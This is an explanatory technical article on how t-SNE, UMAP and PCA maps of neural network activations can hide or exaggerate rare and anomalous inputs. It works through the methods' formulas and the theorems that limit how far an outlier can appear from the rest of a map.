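# Do two-dimensional maps of neural network activations distort rare or anomalous inputs?

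## What does a two-dimensional map of activations show?

A two-dimensional map of neural network activations is a scatter plot in which each point represents one input to the network, such as a photograph or a word. Ideally, points are close together when the network processed their inputs in a similar way. Researchers draw these maps because the network produces hundreds or thousands of numbers for each input, too many for anyone to read usefully. The best-known algorithms for making them, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, from 2008) and UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, from 2018), both try to keep similar inputs close together.

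Many people then look for points that stand apart on the map, expecting these to be the unusual inputs. Specialists disagree about how reliable this is. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) write in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that outliers and processing errors are immediately visible on a map. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE map does not always show how extreme an outlier is. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because an input can be unusual in several ways, and a method that shows one of them may hide another.

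### From inputs to points

A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit outputs a number when an input passes through. The list of numbers that one layer produces for one input is an activation vector. Language models read text as tokens (a word or part of a word), and every token has its own activation vector at every layer. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) examined two language models in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. In one of them, LLaMa-7B, each activation vector contains 4,096 numbers. They ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens each through the model, which produced 131,072 vectors at a single layer.

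Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Similarly, 4,096 numbers specify a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the formula for distance works the same way. This is called the original space, where the activation vectors lie before anyone makes a map.

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) built clouds of this sort from an image classifier called InceptionV1. They fed it 300,000 photographs, 300 from each of 1,000 classes, and got 300,000 points per layer, in 256 dimensions at one early layer and 512 at a later one. The network applies the same units to many patches of an image (a grid of 14 by 14 at one layer), but they kept only one randomly chosen patch per photograph. A strange object elsewhere in the photograph may therefore leave little trace in the corresponding point.

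The distance between two activation vectors is usually Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. A small distance means that the layer responded to the two inputs in nearly the same way, though a person might not find them alike. A point's nearest neighbours are the points at the smallest distance from it. The density around a point is measured by how many points lie within a given radius of it.

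These distances have no fixed scale. Rathore and colleagues found clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels isolated points as outliers. They tuned its radius to each layer, with values from 260 at the last layer to 1,750 at a middle one. A distance of 500 would be large in one layer but small in another, so a point is far away only relative to the distances between other points. Distances also tend to even out in high dimensions, as de Bodt and colleagues note, and a point's nearest neighbour may be only slightly nearer than a point picked at random.

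### Why people draw maps

A map is a two-dimensional picture in which each point represents one activation vector. The literature usually calls it an embedding, a word also used for a model's own vectors. Researchers most often colour the points by class to see whether the classes form separate groups. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), a tool for inspecting image classifiers, draws such a map for each layer. Its developers tried four methods of drawing the maps and preferred the look of the clusters from t-SNE and UMAP, but warned that all such methods often distort distances.

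Colour also helps find wrong labels, because a point with the colour of one class in the middle of another is worth inspecting. Astronomers do this with classifiers that separate real detections in the sky from artefacts. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a UMAP map of the classifier's second-to-last layer to find mislabelled examples and recurring kinds of failure. For medical images, *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (2025) pairs a map of the model's vectors with a map of the raw data, so that a user can judge whether a grouping comes from the model or was already obvious in the pixels.

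Other users look for single strange inputs. The demonstration picture of *Embedding Atlas* (2025), an open-source viewer from Apple, shows 196,630 wine reviews as points. The user has picked out one point as an outlier to read its review. People use these maps hoping to notice something that nobody thought to test for. De Bodt and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey's claim that "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". They also report their own discoveries, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts.

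Anomalies sometimes stand out on a map. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) contains a UMAP map of an image classifier, ResNet50, with a clear outlier that corresponds to Chinese text. Such text is a known flaw of ImageNet, the photograph collection used, because it accompanies certain images but is unrelated to what they depict. Each point on the map is a unit of the network, represented by the 50 images that activate it most, so the example doesn't show that an anomalous input will stand out.

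### Two ways to flatten a cloud of points

Principal component analysis (PCA) maps points along two axes: the direction in which they spread out most, and the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. It discards differences in all other directions. This can shorten distances between points but never lengthen them, so points far apart on a PCA map are also far apart in the original data, but points that overlap on the map may not be close. In genetic data from 26 human populations, de Bodt and colleagues saw one group overlap others on the first two axes but separate cleanly along the third. A PCA map can leave out most of the spread. The map looked blurred for 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into lists of 768 numbers, and its two axes held 6.6% of the variance (the total spread).

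Neighbour embedding methods, which include t-SNE and UMAP, record which points are near neighbours in the original space, then move points around on the page until near neighbours sit together and the rest are apart, instead of projecting the data as PCA does. On the Wikipedia paragraphs this worked far better than PCA, and recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics formed separate clusters. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) stress in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* that PCA has a formula that gives any vector a position, and that a slightly different vector gets a slightly different position. A neighbour embedding sets all positions jointly, so it doesn't guarantee that similar vectors will land close together. Distances between clusters also carry little meaning, so de Bodt and colleagues advise leaving the tick marks off the axes.

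### Five ways for an input to be unusual

The simplest case is an isolated outlier, a point far from all or nearly all others. In both GPT-2 and LLaMa, Ning and colleagues found that the first token of a passage has a much longer activation vector than later tokens, which leaves it isolated from the rest of its passage. For some pictures they rescaled the vectors to equal length, which removes whatever part of the isolation came from length. A point can therefore be an outlier under one measure of distance and much less of one under another.

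When the 64 LLaMa passages are pooled, their first vectors form a rare group, meaning a small set of inputs that resemble each other and differ from the rest. Every passage opens with the same start marker, and nothing comes before it, so these 64 vectors are identical. A more practical example is the coloured band-aid in some skin-cancer photographs, which *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) lists among the irrelevant features that image classifiers pick up. If a few dozen photographs out of many thousands contain one, each may have the others as close neighbours, and a search for isolated points would then miss them all.

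An input may also lie between clusters. Rathore and colleagues studied ResNet-18, an image classifier, and found a small cluster that mixed horses and deer, with separate branches of only deer and only horses leading out of it. An image from the mixed cluster is unusual because it belongs to neither class, even if it is not far from other images, and researchers usually want the map to show that it lies between the two.

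A stranger case is a point near the average of all the vectors, a region that is typically almost empty in high dimensions. Suppose that every point lies 10 units from the average and that the directions from the average to any two points are roughly at right angles, as happens with scattered data in many dimensions. Two ordinary points are then about 14 units apart (the square root of 10² + 10²), but a new point at the average is only 10 units from each of them, so it is the nearest neighbour of every point. Bergam and colleagues put a point at the average of 400 others in 2,000 dimensions, and it became the nearest neighbour of most of them. They placed it there deliberately, so how often real inputs land near the average would have to be measured separately.

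Finally, an input can be extreme in one direction while its distances to other inputs barely change. Many researchers suspect that networks represent concepts as directions in the original space, an idea that Ning and colleagues describe as useful but unproven. If ordinary inputs lie 100 units apart but vary by only 0.1 along one direction, an input 3 units out along that direction is at thirty times the usual variation. Yet its distance from a typical point rises only from 100 to about 100.05, and its list of nearest neighbours hardly changes. PCA tends to drop such a direction because it has so little variance. Routine preparation of the data can have the same effect. Ning and colleagues, for example, used PCA to cut their LLaMa vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512 before drawing any maps. They say such a step has minimal impact on results, which is plausible for broad patterns but much less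 safe to assume for an anomaly of this kind.

Whether a two-dimensional map distorts an anomaly depends on the anomaly as well as the method. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it usually places an isolated outlier far from the other points, since a very distant point adds a lot of variance by itself. For the same reason, PCA hides an input that differs from the others only in a direction with little variance.

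### Hidden anomalies and invented ones

In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) describe two ways a map can go wrong. It can omit structure that is in the data, or show structure that isn't. The first error hides a real anomaly when the map places it inside or at the edge of a cluster of ordinary points. Those points are false neighbours, near the anomaly on the map but not in the original space. The second error creates a false anomaly when the map places one or a few ordinary points away from their neighbours in the original space.

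Rathore and colleagues found an example of the hiding error in InceptionV1. They clustered a layer's activations in the original space and found a structure that splits into images of animal legs and images of human faces. The same points were scattered across t-SNE and UMAP maps of the layer, and PCA on all 300,000 points didn't reveal the structure either. To rule out an artifact of the clustering, they ran PCA on only the roughly 86,000 points in the surrounding region. The structure's points then separated from the others, so the difference was real.

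Ros and colleagues show that a map can contain patterns that are not in the data. They scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat plane in three-dimensional space, so a perfect two-dimensional map exists. PCA recovers it, but a t-SNE map of the same points, at an ordinary setting, contains such patterns. Two standard quality scores, one based on distances and one on neighbours, were nearly the same for both maps, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a particular gap or clump is real.

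Which error matters more depends on how the map is used. An invented anomaly does fairly little harm when someone is screening data, because they will open the input, look up its neighbours in the original space and find it ordinary. It is a serious error when someone publishes the map as evidence of a new subgroup. A hidden anomaly is worse for the screener, because the point looks like every other point in its cluster and they have no reason to open it.

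## How do t-SNE and UMAP place a point?

Both t-SNE and UMAP begin by giving each pair of points in the original space an affinity, a weight that is high when the two points are close. They then move the points on the map according to these weights, without copying any distance from the original space.

A method that tries to preserve the distances between points can produce a worse map than one that mostly ignores them. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which dates from the 1950s, arranges the points so that all the distances between them match the originals as closely as possible. When de Bodt and colleagues ran it on their Wikipedia paragraphs, the result was even fuzzier than the PCA map. The distances in that data are nearly all alike, and thousands of points can't all be equally far apart on a plane. Neighbour embeddings avoid this problem because they use the distances mainly to decide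 which points are neighbours.

### Affinities in t-SNE

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), takes one point *i* at a time and divides a total weight of 1 among all the others. The share of point *j* is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{G_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} G_{ik}}, \qquad G_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points in the original space and $\sigma_i$ is a width that belongs to point *i* alone. The weight $G_{ij}$ follows a bell curve (a Gaussian), which falls very quickly with distance. Dividing by the total of these weights makes the shares add up to 1.

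Suppose there are only three other points, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the width is 1. The bell curve gives them 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. Dividing by the total, 0.753, gives shares of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The nearest point's share is about 55 times the farthest point's, although the farthest point is only three times as far away.

The width determines how far the weight spreads. At a width of 2, the same three points would have shares of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Users don't choose the widths themselves. They choose one number for the whole dataset, the perplexity, and t-SNE searches for the width that gives each point's shares that perplexity:

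$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. If *k* neighbours had equal shares and all other points had none, the perplexity would be exactly *k*, so you can read the perplexity as an effective number of neighbours. In the example, it is about 1.7 at width 1 and 2.8 at width 2. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

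Every point must have the same perplexity, so points in crowded regions get small widths and points in sparse regions get large ones. This removes much of the information about density and gives a distant outlier substantial affinities to points far from it.

The shares in the two directions can differ a lot. Point *j* may have a share of 0.81 among *i*'s neighbours, while *i* has a share of only 0.01 among *j*'s because *j* has many closer neighbours. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of points, *n*:

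$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

With 10,000 points, this pair has an affinity of 0.41/10,000, or 0.000041. The affinities of all pairs now add up to 1, and those of any one point add up to more than 1/(2*n*). Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted this minimum because, with a single width for all the data, an outlier would have almost no affinity to any other point, and the other points would barely determine its position on the map.

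### Moving the points

For the map, t-SNE computes a second set of affinities from the map distances $d_{ij}$, using a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1/(1 + d_{ij}^2)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k \neq l} \frac{1}{1 + d_{kl}^2}$$

This is the Student-t curve that gives the method its "t". It falls much more slowly than a bell curve, for reasons that will become clear below. A good map is one where each $q_{ij}$ is close to the corresponding $p_{ij}$, and t-SNE measures the total mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

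$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This loss is zero if the two sets of affinities agree perfectly, but some errors increase it more than others. If a pair has an affinity of 0.01 in the original space and only 0.0001 on the map, because the map has pulled two neighbours apart, the pair adds about 0.046 to the loss. If the two numbers are swapped, because the map has put two distant points close together, the pair's own term is about -0.0005. This error still adds to the total loss, because the map affinities add up to 1 and a higher affinity for this pair leaves less for the others. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this penalty small when they describe the same kind of loss in an earlier method, SNE.

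t-SNE's loss therefore penalises separated neighbours far more heavily than false neighbours. This is the wrong way round for anomaly screening, because false neighbours are what hide an anomaly. The Student-t curve partly compensates by pushing dissimilar points apart much more strongly than SNE did.

t-SNE lowers the loss by gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly shifts every point a little in the direction that reduces *C* fastest. With $y_i$ for the position of point *i* on the map, the gradient is

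$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij}) \, \frac{y_i - y_j}{1 + d_{ij}^2}$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs. The $p_{ij}$ term pulls point *i* towards point *j*, and the $q_{ij}$ term pushes it away. The pull is stronger when the map affinity $q_{ij}$ is lower than $p_{ij}$, and the push is stronger when it is higher. Every pair repels, but only pairs with some affinity in the original space also attract.

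The pull also has a longer range than the push. For a given affinity, the pull is strongest at a map distance of 1 and still has a fifth of that strength at a distance of 10. At that distance, the push between two points has fallen to about 0.3% of its maximum. The pull can therefore still bring neighbours back together if they end up far apart early on.

In the original experiments, the points started in a tiny random clump and moved for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the $p_{ij}$ by 4, which is called early exaggeration. This makes the clusters contract, leaving empty space for them to move past each other. The result still depends on the starting positions, because the loss has many local minima (layouts that no small shift can improve). De Bodt and colleagues therefore favour software that starts from an informative layout rather than a random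 one.

Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, with a perplexity of 40, after using PCA to reduce each image's 784 pixel values to 30 numbers. The ten digits formed almost perfectly separate clusters. Some images landed in the wrong digit's cluster, and most of these were distorted, often so badly that they were hard to identify. Without colours to mark the labels, these malformed digits would have looked like ordinary members of the clusters they landed in.

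### The crowding problem

Even with a perfect optimiser, a plane has too little room for some high-dimensional arrangements of points. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from each other, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, whereas in ten dimensions 11 points can.

Volume is an even bigger problem. The volume of a ball of radius *r* in *m* dimensions is proportional to $r^m$, so the shell between radius *r* and radius 2*r* has $2^m - 1$ times the volume of the ball inside it. That is 3 times in two dimensions and 1,023 times in ten.

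If data is spread evenly through ten dimensions, then for every point within distance *r* of point *i*, 1,023 others lie between *r* and 2*r*. On a two-dimensional map, the ring between *r* and 2*r* has room for only 3 at the same density. Area grows with the square of the radius, and 32² is 1,024, so the ring would have to extend to 32*r* to give the 1,023 points as much space as the inner points have. A map that draws small distances correctly therefore places points at moderate distances much too far out.

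SNE used a bell curve both in the original space and on the map, so these displaced points are much too far away for their affinities. Each pulls inwards only weakly, but there are so many that together they draw the map's points towards the centre and close the gaps between clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

The Student-t curve relieves it by letting moderate distances become large on the map. The table below shows the map distance at which each curve equals the bell-curve weight in the original space, for a width of 1. It treats each pair separately and omits the division by a total, so distances on a real map will differ.

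| Distance in the original space | Weight | Map distance with a bell curve (SNE) | Map distance with a Student-t curve (t-SNE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 2.8 | 54.6 |

A bell curve keeps map distances in proportion to the original ones, but with a Student-t curve, a point three times as far away as another should be about twelve times as far away on the map. This leaves room for the many points at moderate distances and opens clear gaps between clusters.

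A wide gap on a t-SNE map may correspond to a modest one in the original space. At greater distances, the map loses even the order of the distances. The weight is about 10⁻²² at 10 widths and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at 20 widths, and neither produces any noticeable pull. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a point's distance on the map about whether it was originally 10 or 20 widths away. Bergam and colleagues prove a related limit for the extremity of outliers.

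### What UMAP does differently

UMAP, from *UMAP* (2018) by McInnes, Healy and Melville, follows the same broad plan with other formulas. It first builds a k-nearest-neighbour graph, which links each point to its *k* closest points (15 by default). All other pairs have an affinity of zero. For the linked points, UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, $\rho_i$, before applying a curve:

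$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{D_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad \text{with } \sigma_i \text{ such that } \sum_j v_{j|i} = \log_2 k$$

For the same three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, with *k* = 3, UMAP first subtracts the nearest distance, leaving 0, 1 and 2. It then chooses a local width that makes the weights add up to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58. That width is about 1.13, which gives weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. These fall more gently than t-SNE's weights, which are shares of a fixed total of 1. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of exactly 1, however far away it is, which matters a great deal for a distant outlier.

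As in t-SNE, the weights in the two directions can differ. UMAP combines them with a rule called the fuzzy union:

$$v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}\,v_{i|j}$$

This is also the formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51. If *j* is one of *i*'s nearest neighbours but *i* is not one of *j*'s, the weights might be 0.41 and 0, which combine to 0.41. t-SNE averages the two weights, which would give 0.205.

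On the map, UMAP uses the curve $w_{ij} = 1/(1 + a\,d_{ij}^{2b})$. The constants *a* and *b* depend on how tightly the user allows points to pack, and if both are 1 this is t-SNE's curve without the division by *Z*. The loss, as the UMAP paper states it, is a cross-entropy, which up to a constant is

$$-\sum_{i<j} \left[\, v_{ij} \log w_{ij} + (1 - v_{ij}) \log (1 - w_{ij}) \,\right]$$

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes apart points with a weak link or none. Computing the second term takes a long time on a large dataset because it covers almost every pair. The software therefore uses negative sampling. It picks a linked pair and pulls the two points together, then draws a few other points at random (5 by default) and pushes them away.

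This shortcut changes the result. *From t-SNE to UMAP with Contrastive Learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss the program actually minimises has only about *m*/*n* of the repulsion in the published formula, where *m* is the number of random points per link and *n* is the total number of points. With *m* = 5 and *n* = 10,000, that fraction is 1/2,000.

The random pushes can also move ordinary points out of place. In UMAP, the push between two points grows without limit as their map distance approaches zero. When Damrich and colleagues ran UMAP on handwritten digits without the usual gradual reduction of the step size, the clusters became fuzzy because random pushes threw points out of them. Standard UMAP largely prevents this by shrinking its steps to zero, but a random push can still turn an ordinary input into a stray point on the map. A second run with different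 random draws is an easy way to check for this.

The exact values of UMAP's affinities have little effect on its maps. Damrich and colleagues gave every link between neighbours the same weight in both t-SNE and UMAP, because earlier studies had found that this leaves the maps practically unchanged. De Bodt and colleagues, who include UMAP's lead author, McInnes, also consider the choice of weights unimportant. If so, a map depends mainly on which points are neighbours and hardly at all on how far apart they are. However, these comparisons were about the overall look of the maps, and a single unusual point could still move when the weights change.

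### Why UMAP clusters look tighter

Since the affinities hardly matter, the visible difference between t-SNE and UMAP must come mostly from the balance of attraction and repulsion. In t-SNE, the total *Z* changes as the points move and typically ends up between 50*n* and 100*n*. Damrich and colleagues show that negative sampling is roughly equivalent to replacing *Z* with a fixed constant, the number of pairs divided by *m*.

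With *m* = 5, this constant is about 10 million for 10,000 points, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for t-SNE. For 100,000 points it is about a billion, compared with 5 to 10 million. Dividing by a larger constant makes every map affinity smaller, so linked points have to move closer together to compensate. This makes the clusters contract, and the effect should get stronger as the dataset grows.

The derivation assumes that some layout can match the affinities perfectly, which Damrich and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Their experiment is more convincing. They built a version of t-SNE with an adjustable constant and ran it on handwritten digits. When they used t-SNE's value, the map closely resembled a t-SNE map. Changing only the constant to UMAP's value made it closely resemble a UMAP map, and at still higher values the clusters began to merge.

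A tight cluster on a UMAP map is therefore poor evidence that its inputs are especially alike. The balance also affects which groups a reader notices. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised small ones, such as individual countries within the topic of countries. Damrich and colleagues recommend looking at several maps made with different constants before trusting a feature of any one.

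### Could a better method keep every neighbour?

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours, no algorithm that draws maps of a fixed dimension can avoid these distortions. The result therefore applies beyond t-SNE and UMAP, but it holds only under certain conditions.

They represent the data as a graph of *n* points, with a link between every two neighbours. A map preserves the graph at level α if there is some radius *r* such that all neighbours are less than *r* apart on the map and all non-neighbours are at least α*r* apart. The definition puts no other constraint on the distances. At α = 1, a reader could find all the neighbours of a point by drawing a circle of radius *r* around it. Below 1, the distances between neighbours and between non-neighbours may overlap,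 and above 1 there must be a gap between them.

A flat map can't always show correctly which points are neighbours. Suppose a point has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. On the map, all six must lie within *r* of the central point. Two of them must then be at most 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, which puts them within *r* of each other, so they wrongly look like neighbours. A plane has room for only five such points, while ten-dimensional space has room for at least 20, two along each axis.

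The general theorem covers every α between 0 and 2 and all kinds of metric space, including curved ones. For more than 82 points, at least a fraction $1 - 2^{-n/5}$ of all graphs require a dimension of at least

$$\frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2 \log(8/\alpha)}$$

Dimension here means doubling dimension, the smallest *d* such that $2^d$ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. For the plane it is 3. The bound grows without limit as *n* increases, so no fixed dimension is enough for all dataset sizes, but it grows very slowly. At α = 1 and 10,000 points it is about 1.9, which does not rule out a flat map, and it passes 3 only above roughly a million points.

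Ordinary Euclidean space requires many more dimensions. If the map must cleanly separate neighbours from non-neighbours (α = 1), at least a fraction $1 - 2^{-n}$ of all graphs need at least *n*/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which is about 666 for 10,000 points. If neighbours and non-neighbours may overlap (α below 1), a dimension proportional to the logarithm of *n* is enough.

Snoeck and colleagues' "almost all" also depends on counting every possible graph equally. In a typical graph, each point is a neighbour of about half the others, which would be about 5,000 neighbours with 10,000 inputs. The graphs behind t-SNE and UMAP maps have perhaps 15 or 50 neighbours per point, and real activation vectors have structure that random graphs lack.

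Snoeck and colleagues also treat graphs in which every point has exactly *k* neighbours, which is closer to practice. The harsh Euclidean bound does not apply to these graphs, since a dimension of order $k^2 \log n$ is always enough. Most of them still require a dimension that grows with *n*, but the formula gives about 1.6 for 10,000 points with 16 neighbours each at α = 1. This is below 2, so for datasets of ordinary size the theorems do not prove that a sparse neighbour graph won't fit on a plane, although the six-neighbour argument proves it for any dataset that contains the pattern.

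Clear clusters lower the required dimension only in some cases. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs with planted clusters, in which links are more common within a cluster than between clusters. If every point is linked to all others in its cluster, and α is at most 1, the required dimension depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points. With a margin (α above 1), it grows with the logarithm of *n* again, because points in the same cluster can have different neighbours outside it. This is consistent with earlier proofs that t-SNE separates well-clustered data, since a map can show the clusters correctly and still get many individual neighbours wrong.

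The theorems also don't establish how many neighbours a map gets wrong. A map fails the definition if it misplaces a single pair, and Snoeck and colleagues leave open what fraction of neighbourhoods a map of a given dimension could preserve. On real data, a two-dimensional map can preserve much of the data's structure. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a variant of t-SNE to map 6,000 digits, then classified each digit by its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.13% on the map, slightly lower than the 5.75% in the original 784 dimensions.

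That test counts a false neighbour as a success whenever it shows the same digit. It also averages over thousands of mostly ordinary images, so if the map had misplaced a dozen strange digits, they would have added at most 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

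## Why is a distant outlier drawn close to the rest?

t-SNE and UMAP both give every point a fixed amount of affinity to divide among its neighbours, however far away those neighbours are. A distant outlier therefore has neighbours like any other point. On the map, two points have a high affinity only if they are close together, so both methods move the outlier towards the points that happen to be nearest to it in the original space.

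### The outlier's affinities in t-SNE

Suppose an outlier's squared distances to three other points are 10, 11 and 13, and twice the squared width of its bell curve ($2\sigma_i^2$ in t-SNE's formula) is 1. The bell curve gives the three points weights of about 0.000045, 0.000017 and 0.000002. t-SNE then divides each weight by their total, which gives shares of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

Suppose the outlier is farther away, at squared distances of 10,000, 10,001 and 10,003. Each weight then has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point, but the shares are still 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The extra distance multiplies all three weights by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the shares depend only on the differences between the squared distances.

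The differences between an outlier's squared distances to other points usually grow as it moves away. If three points lie in a line at distances 20, 21 and 23 from the outlier, the second and third squared distances exceed the first by 41 and 129. At distances 200, 201 and 203, they exceed it by 401 and 1,209. If the width stayed the same, nearly all of the share would go to the nearest point. However, t-SNE sets each point's width to match the perplexity, so $2\sigma_i^2$ also grows nearly tenfold, and the shares hardly change.

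Ordinary points have many closer neighbours, so almost none of their affinity goes to the outlier in return. t-SNE averages the two directions, which leaves the outlier with a total affinity of about 1/(2*n*), the minimum for any point. The average total is 1/*n*, so an outlier at any distance keeps at least half as much affinity as the average point.

Without this minimum, the outlier would have almost no affinity to any other point, so repulsion would push it outwards until it stood apart. Someone screening for anomalies might have preferred that, though the outlier's distance from the rest would mean little. But removing the minimum would require using a single width for all the data, which van der Maaten and Hinton considered unlikely to suit both dense and sparse regions.

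### Why distance reduces affinity on the map

t-SNE doesn't adjust the map affinities to each point in this way. It uses the same curve, $1/(1+d^2)$, for every pair and divides every result by the same total. A point far from all the others therefore has a small total share, which falls roughly with the square of its distance.

Bergam and colleagues explain the mismatch by comparing the affinities to two kinds of graph. The original affinities resemble a nearest-neighbour graph, which links each point to a set number of its closest points, so even an isolated point has links. The map affinities are more like a radius graph, which links only points within a set distance of each other, so an isolated point has none. t-SNE positions points to make the map affinities match the original ones, which for an outlier requires placing it near other points.

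In SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, each point's shares added up to 1 in the map as well as in the original space, so an outlier's total could match at any distance. The formulas suggest that SNE would still pull the outlier inwards, for a different reason. The map used the same width for every point, and at that width nearly all of a very distant point's share would go to its single nearest neighbour. SNE could match the more even shares of the original space only by moving the point closer.

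### A limit on how extreme an outlier can look

Bergam and colleagues prove that this mismatch limits how far from the rest any t-SNE map can show a point. They measure extremity with the outlier number, written here as *A*. On a flat map, it is the width of the widest empty straight strip that separates one point from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (the largest distance between any two of them):

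$$A = \frac{\text{width of the widest separating strip}}{\max\{1, \text{ diameter of the other points}\}}$$

If the other points are 10 units across and the strip is 25 units wide, *A* is 2.5. If the point lies among the others and no straight line can separate it from them, its outlier number is zero. The outlier number of a dataset or map is that of its most extreme point. The 1 in the formula keeps *A* finite when all the other points coincide. Bergam and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary and say it does not meaningfully affect their results.

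Their Theorem 9 covers any dataset of more than two points, any perplexity and maps of any number of dimensions. For every stationary map, meaning one where the gradient is zero and no point has a net force on it,

$$A \le 3.266 + o_n(1)$$

where the last term vanishes as the number of points grows. The proof puts the limit at about 3.30 for 100 points and 3.27 for 1,000. Bergam and colleagues also give looser figures, about 3.6 in the text of the paper and 4 in their conference slides.

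The proof shows that beyond a certain distance, the pull on the outlier must exceed the push. Take a map of 1,000 points where all but one lie within a region 50 units across. The remaining point is 200 units from the nearest of them, across a strip 200 units wide, so *A* is 4. With index 0 for the outlier, its forces balance only if

$$\sum_i p_{0i}\,\frac{y_0 - y_i}{1+d_{0i}^2} = \sum_i q_{0i}\,\frac{y_0 - y_i}{1+d_{0i}^2}$$

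The left side is the pull and the right side is the push.

The other points all lie in roughly the same direction from the outlier, so their pulls can't cancel out. Bergam and colleagues show that at least a fraction *A*/(1 + *A*) of each pull, or 80% in this example, acts straight across the strip.

The pull also has a minimum strength, because the outlier's affinities in the original space always add up to at least 1/(2*n*), or 0.0005 here. The proof uses no other fact about the original data, so the theorem holds however extreme the outlier was.

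The push has a maximum strength, because the outlier's total share on the map can't be large. If its nearest point is at distance γ and the other points have diameter β, then

$$\sum_i q_{0i} \le \frac{1}{2 + (n-2)\,\dfrac{1+\gamma^2}{1+\beta^2}}$$

The ordinary points are at most β apart, so their pairs take up a large part of the fixed total of 1, leaving little for a point much farther away. With γ = 200 and β = 50, the outlier's share is at most about 0.000063, an eighth of the minimum share in the original space.

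To compare the forces, we must also multiply each share by $d/(1+d^2)$, which is close to 1/*d* at these distances. The other points are between 200 and 250 units away, so the pull across the strip is at least 0.0005 × 0.8/250, or 0.0000016, while the push is at most 0.000063/200, or about 0.0000003. The pull is at least five times the push, so this map can't be stationary.

For the general case, Bergam and colleagues replace the distances with simple bounds and find that any stationary map must satisfy

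$$\frac{A^4(1+A^2)}{2(1+A)^4} \le 2\left(1+\frac{2}{n-2}\right)$$

The left side is about 0.06 when *A* is 1, 1.6 when it is 3 and 3.5 when it is 4. For large *n*, the right side is close to 2, and the left side reaches 2 when *A* is about 3.266.

### How much does the theorem prove?

A point with an outlier number of 3 would be obvious. If the rest of the map were 5 cm wide, the point would be 15 cm away from it. The theorem therefore shows that t-SNE limits how extreme outliers can look, not that it hides them.

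This result is enough to support the claim in the paper's abstract that readers can't reliably tell how extreme an outlier is from a t-SNE map. Points with outlier numbers of 5 and 5,000 in the original space must both have outlier numbers below about 3.3 on the map. Bergam and colleagues also make the stronger claim that t-SNE is the wrong tool for outlier detection. That claim depends on their experiments, in which *A* seldom exceeded 0.2 on a t-SNE map.

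The theorem's limit is much higher than 0.2 partly because its proof covers maps of every size and uses loose bounds. For the 1,000-point map above, the same calculation at other distances shows that the pull must exceed the push beyond about 2.1 diameters.

A rough estimate suggests that the outlier usually ends up much closer still. If the ordinary points fill a disc evenly, a point on the rim has others on only one side, so its total share on the map is about half that of a point in the middle. A distant outlier's total in the original space is also about half the average. The two totals therefore roughly match when the outlier sits at the rim, with no gap between it and the rest. This estimate ignores clusters and the affinities of individual pairs, but it agrees with Bergam and colleagues' observation that t-SNE often drew outliers at the edge of a cluster.

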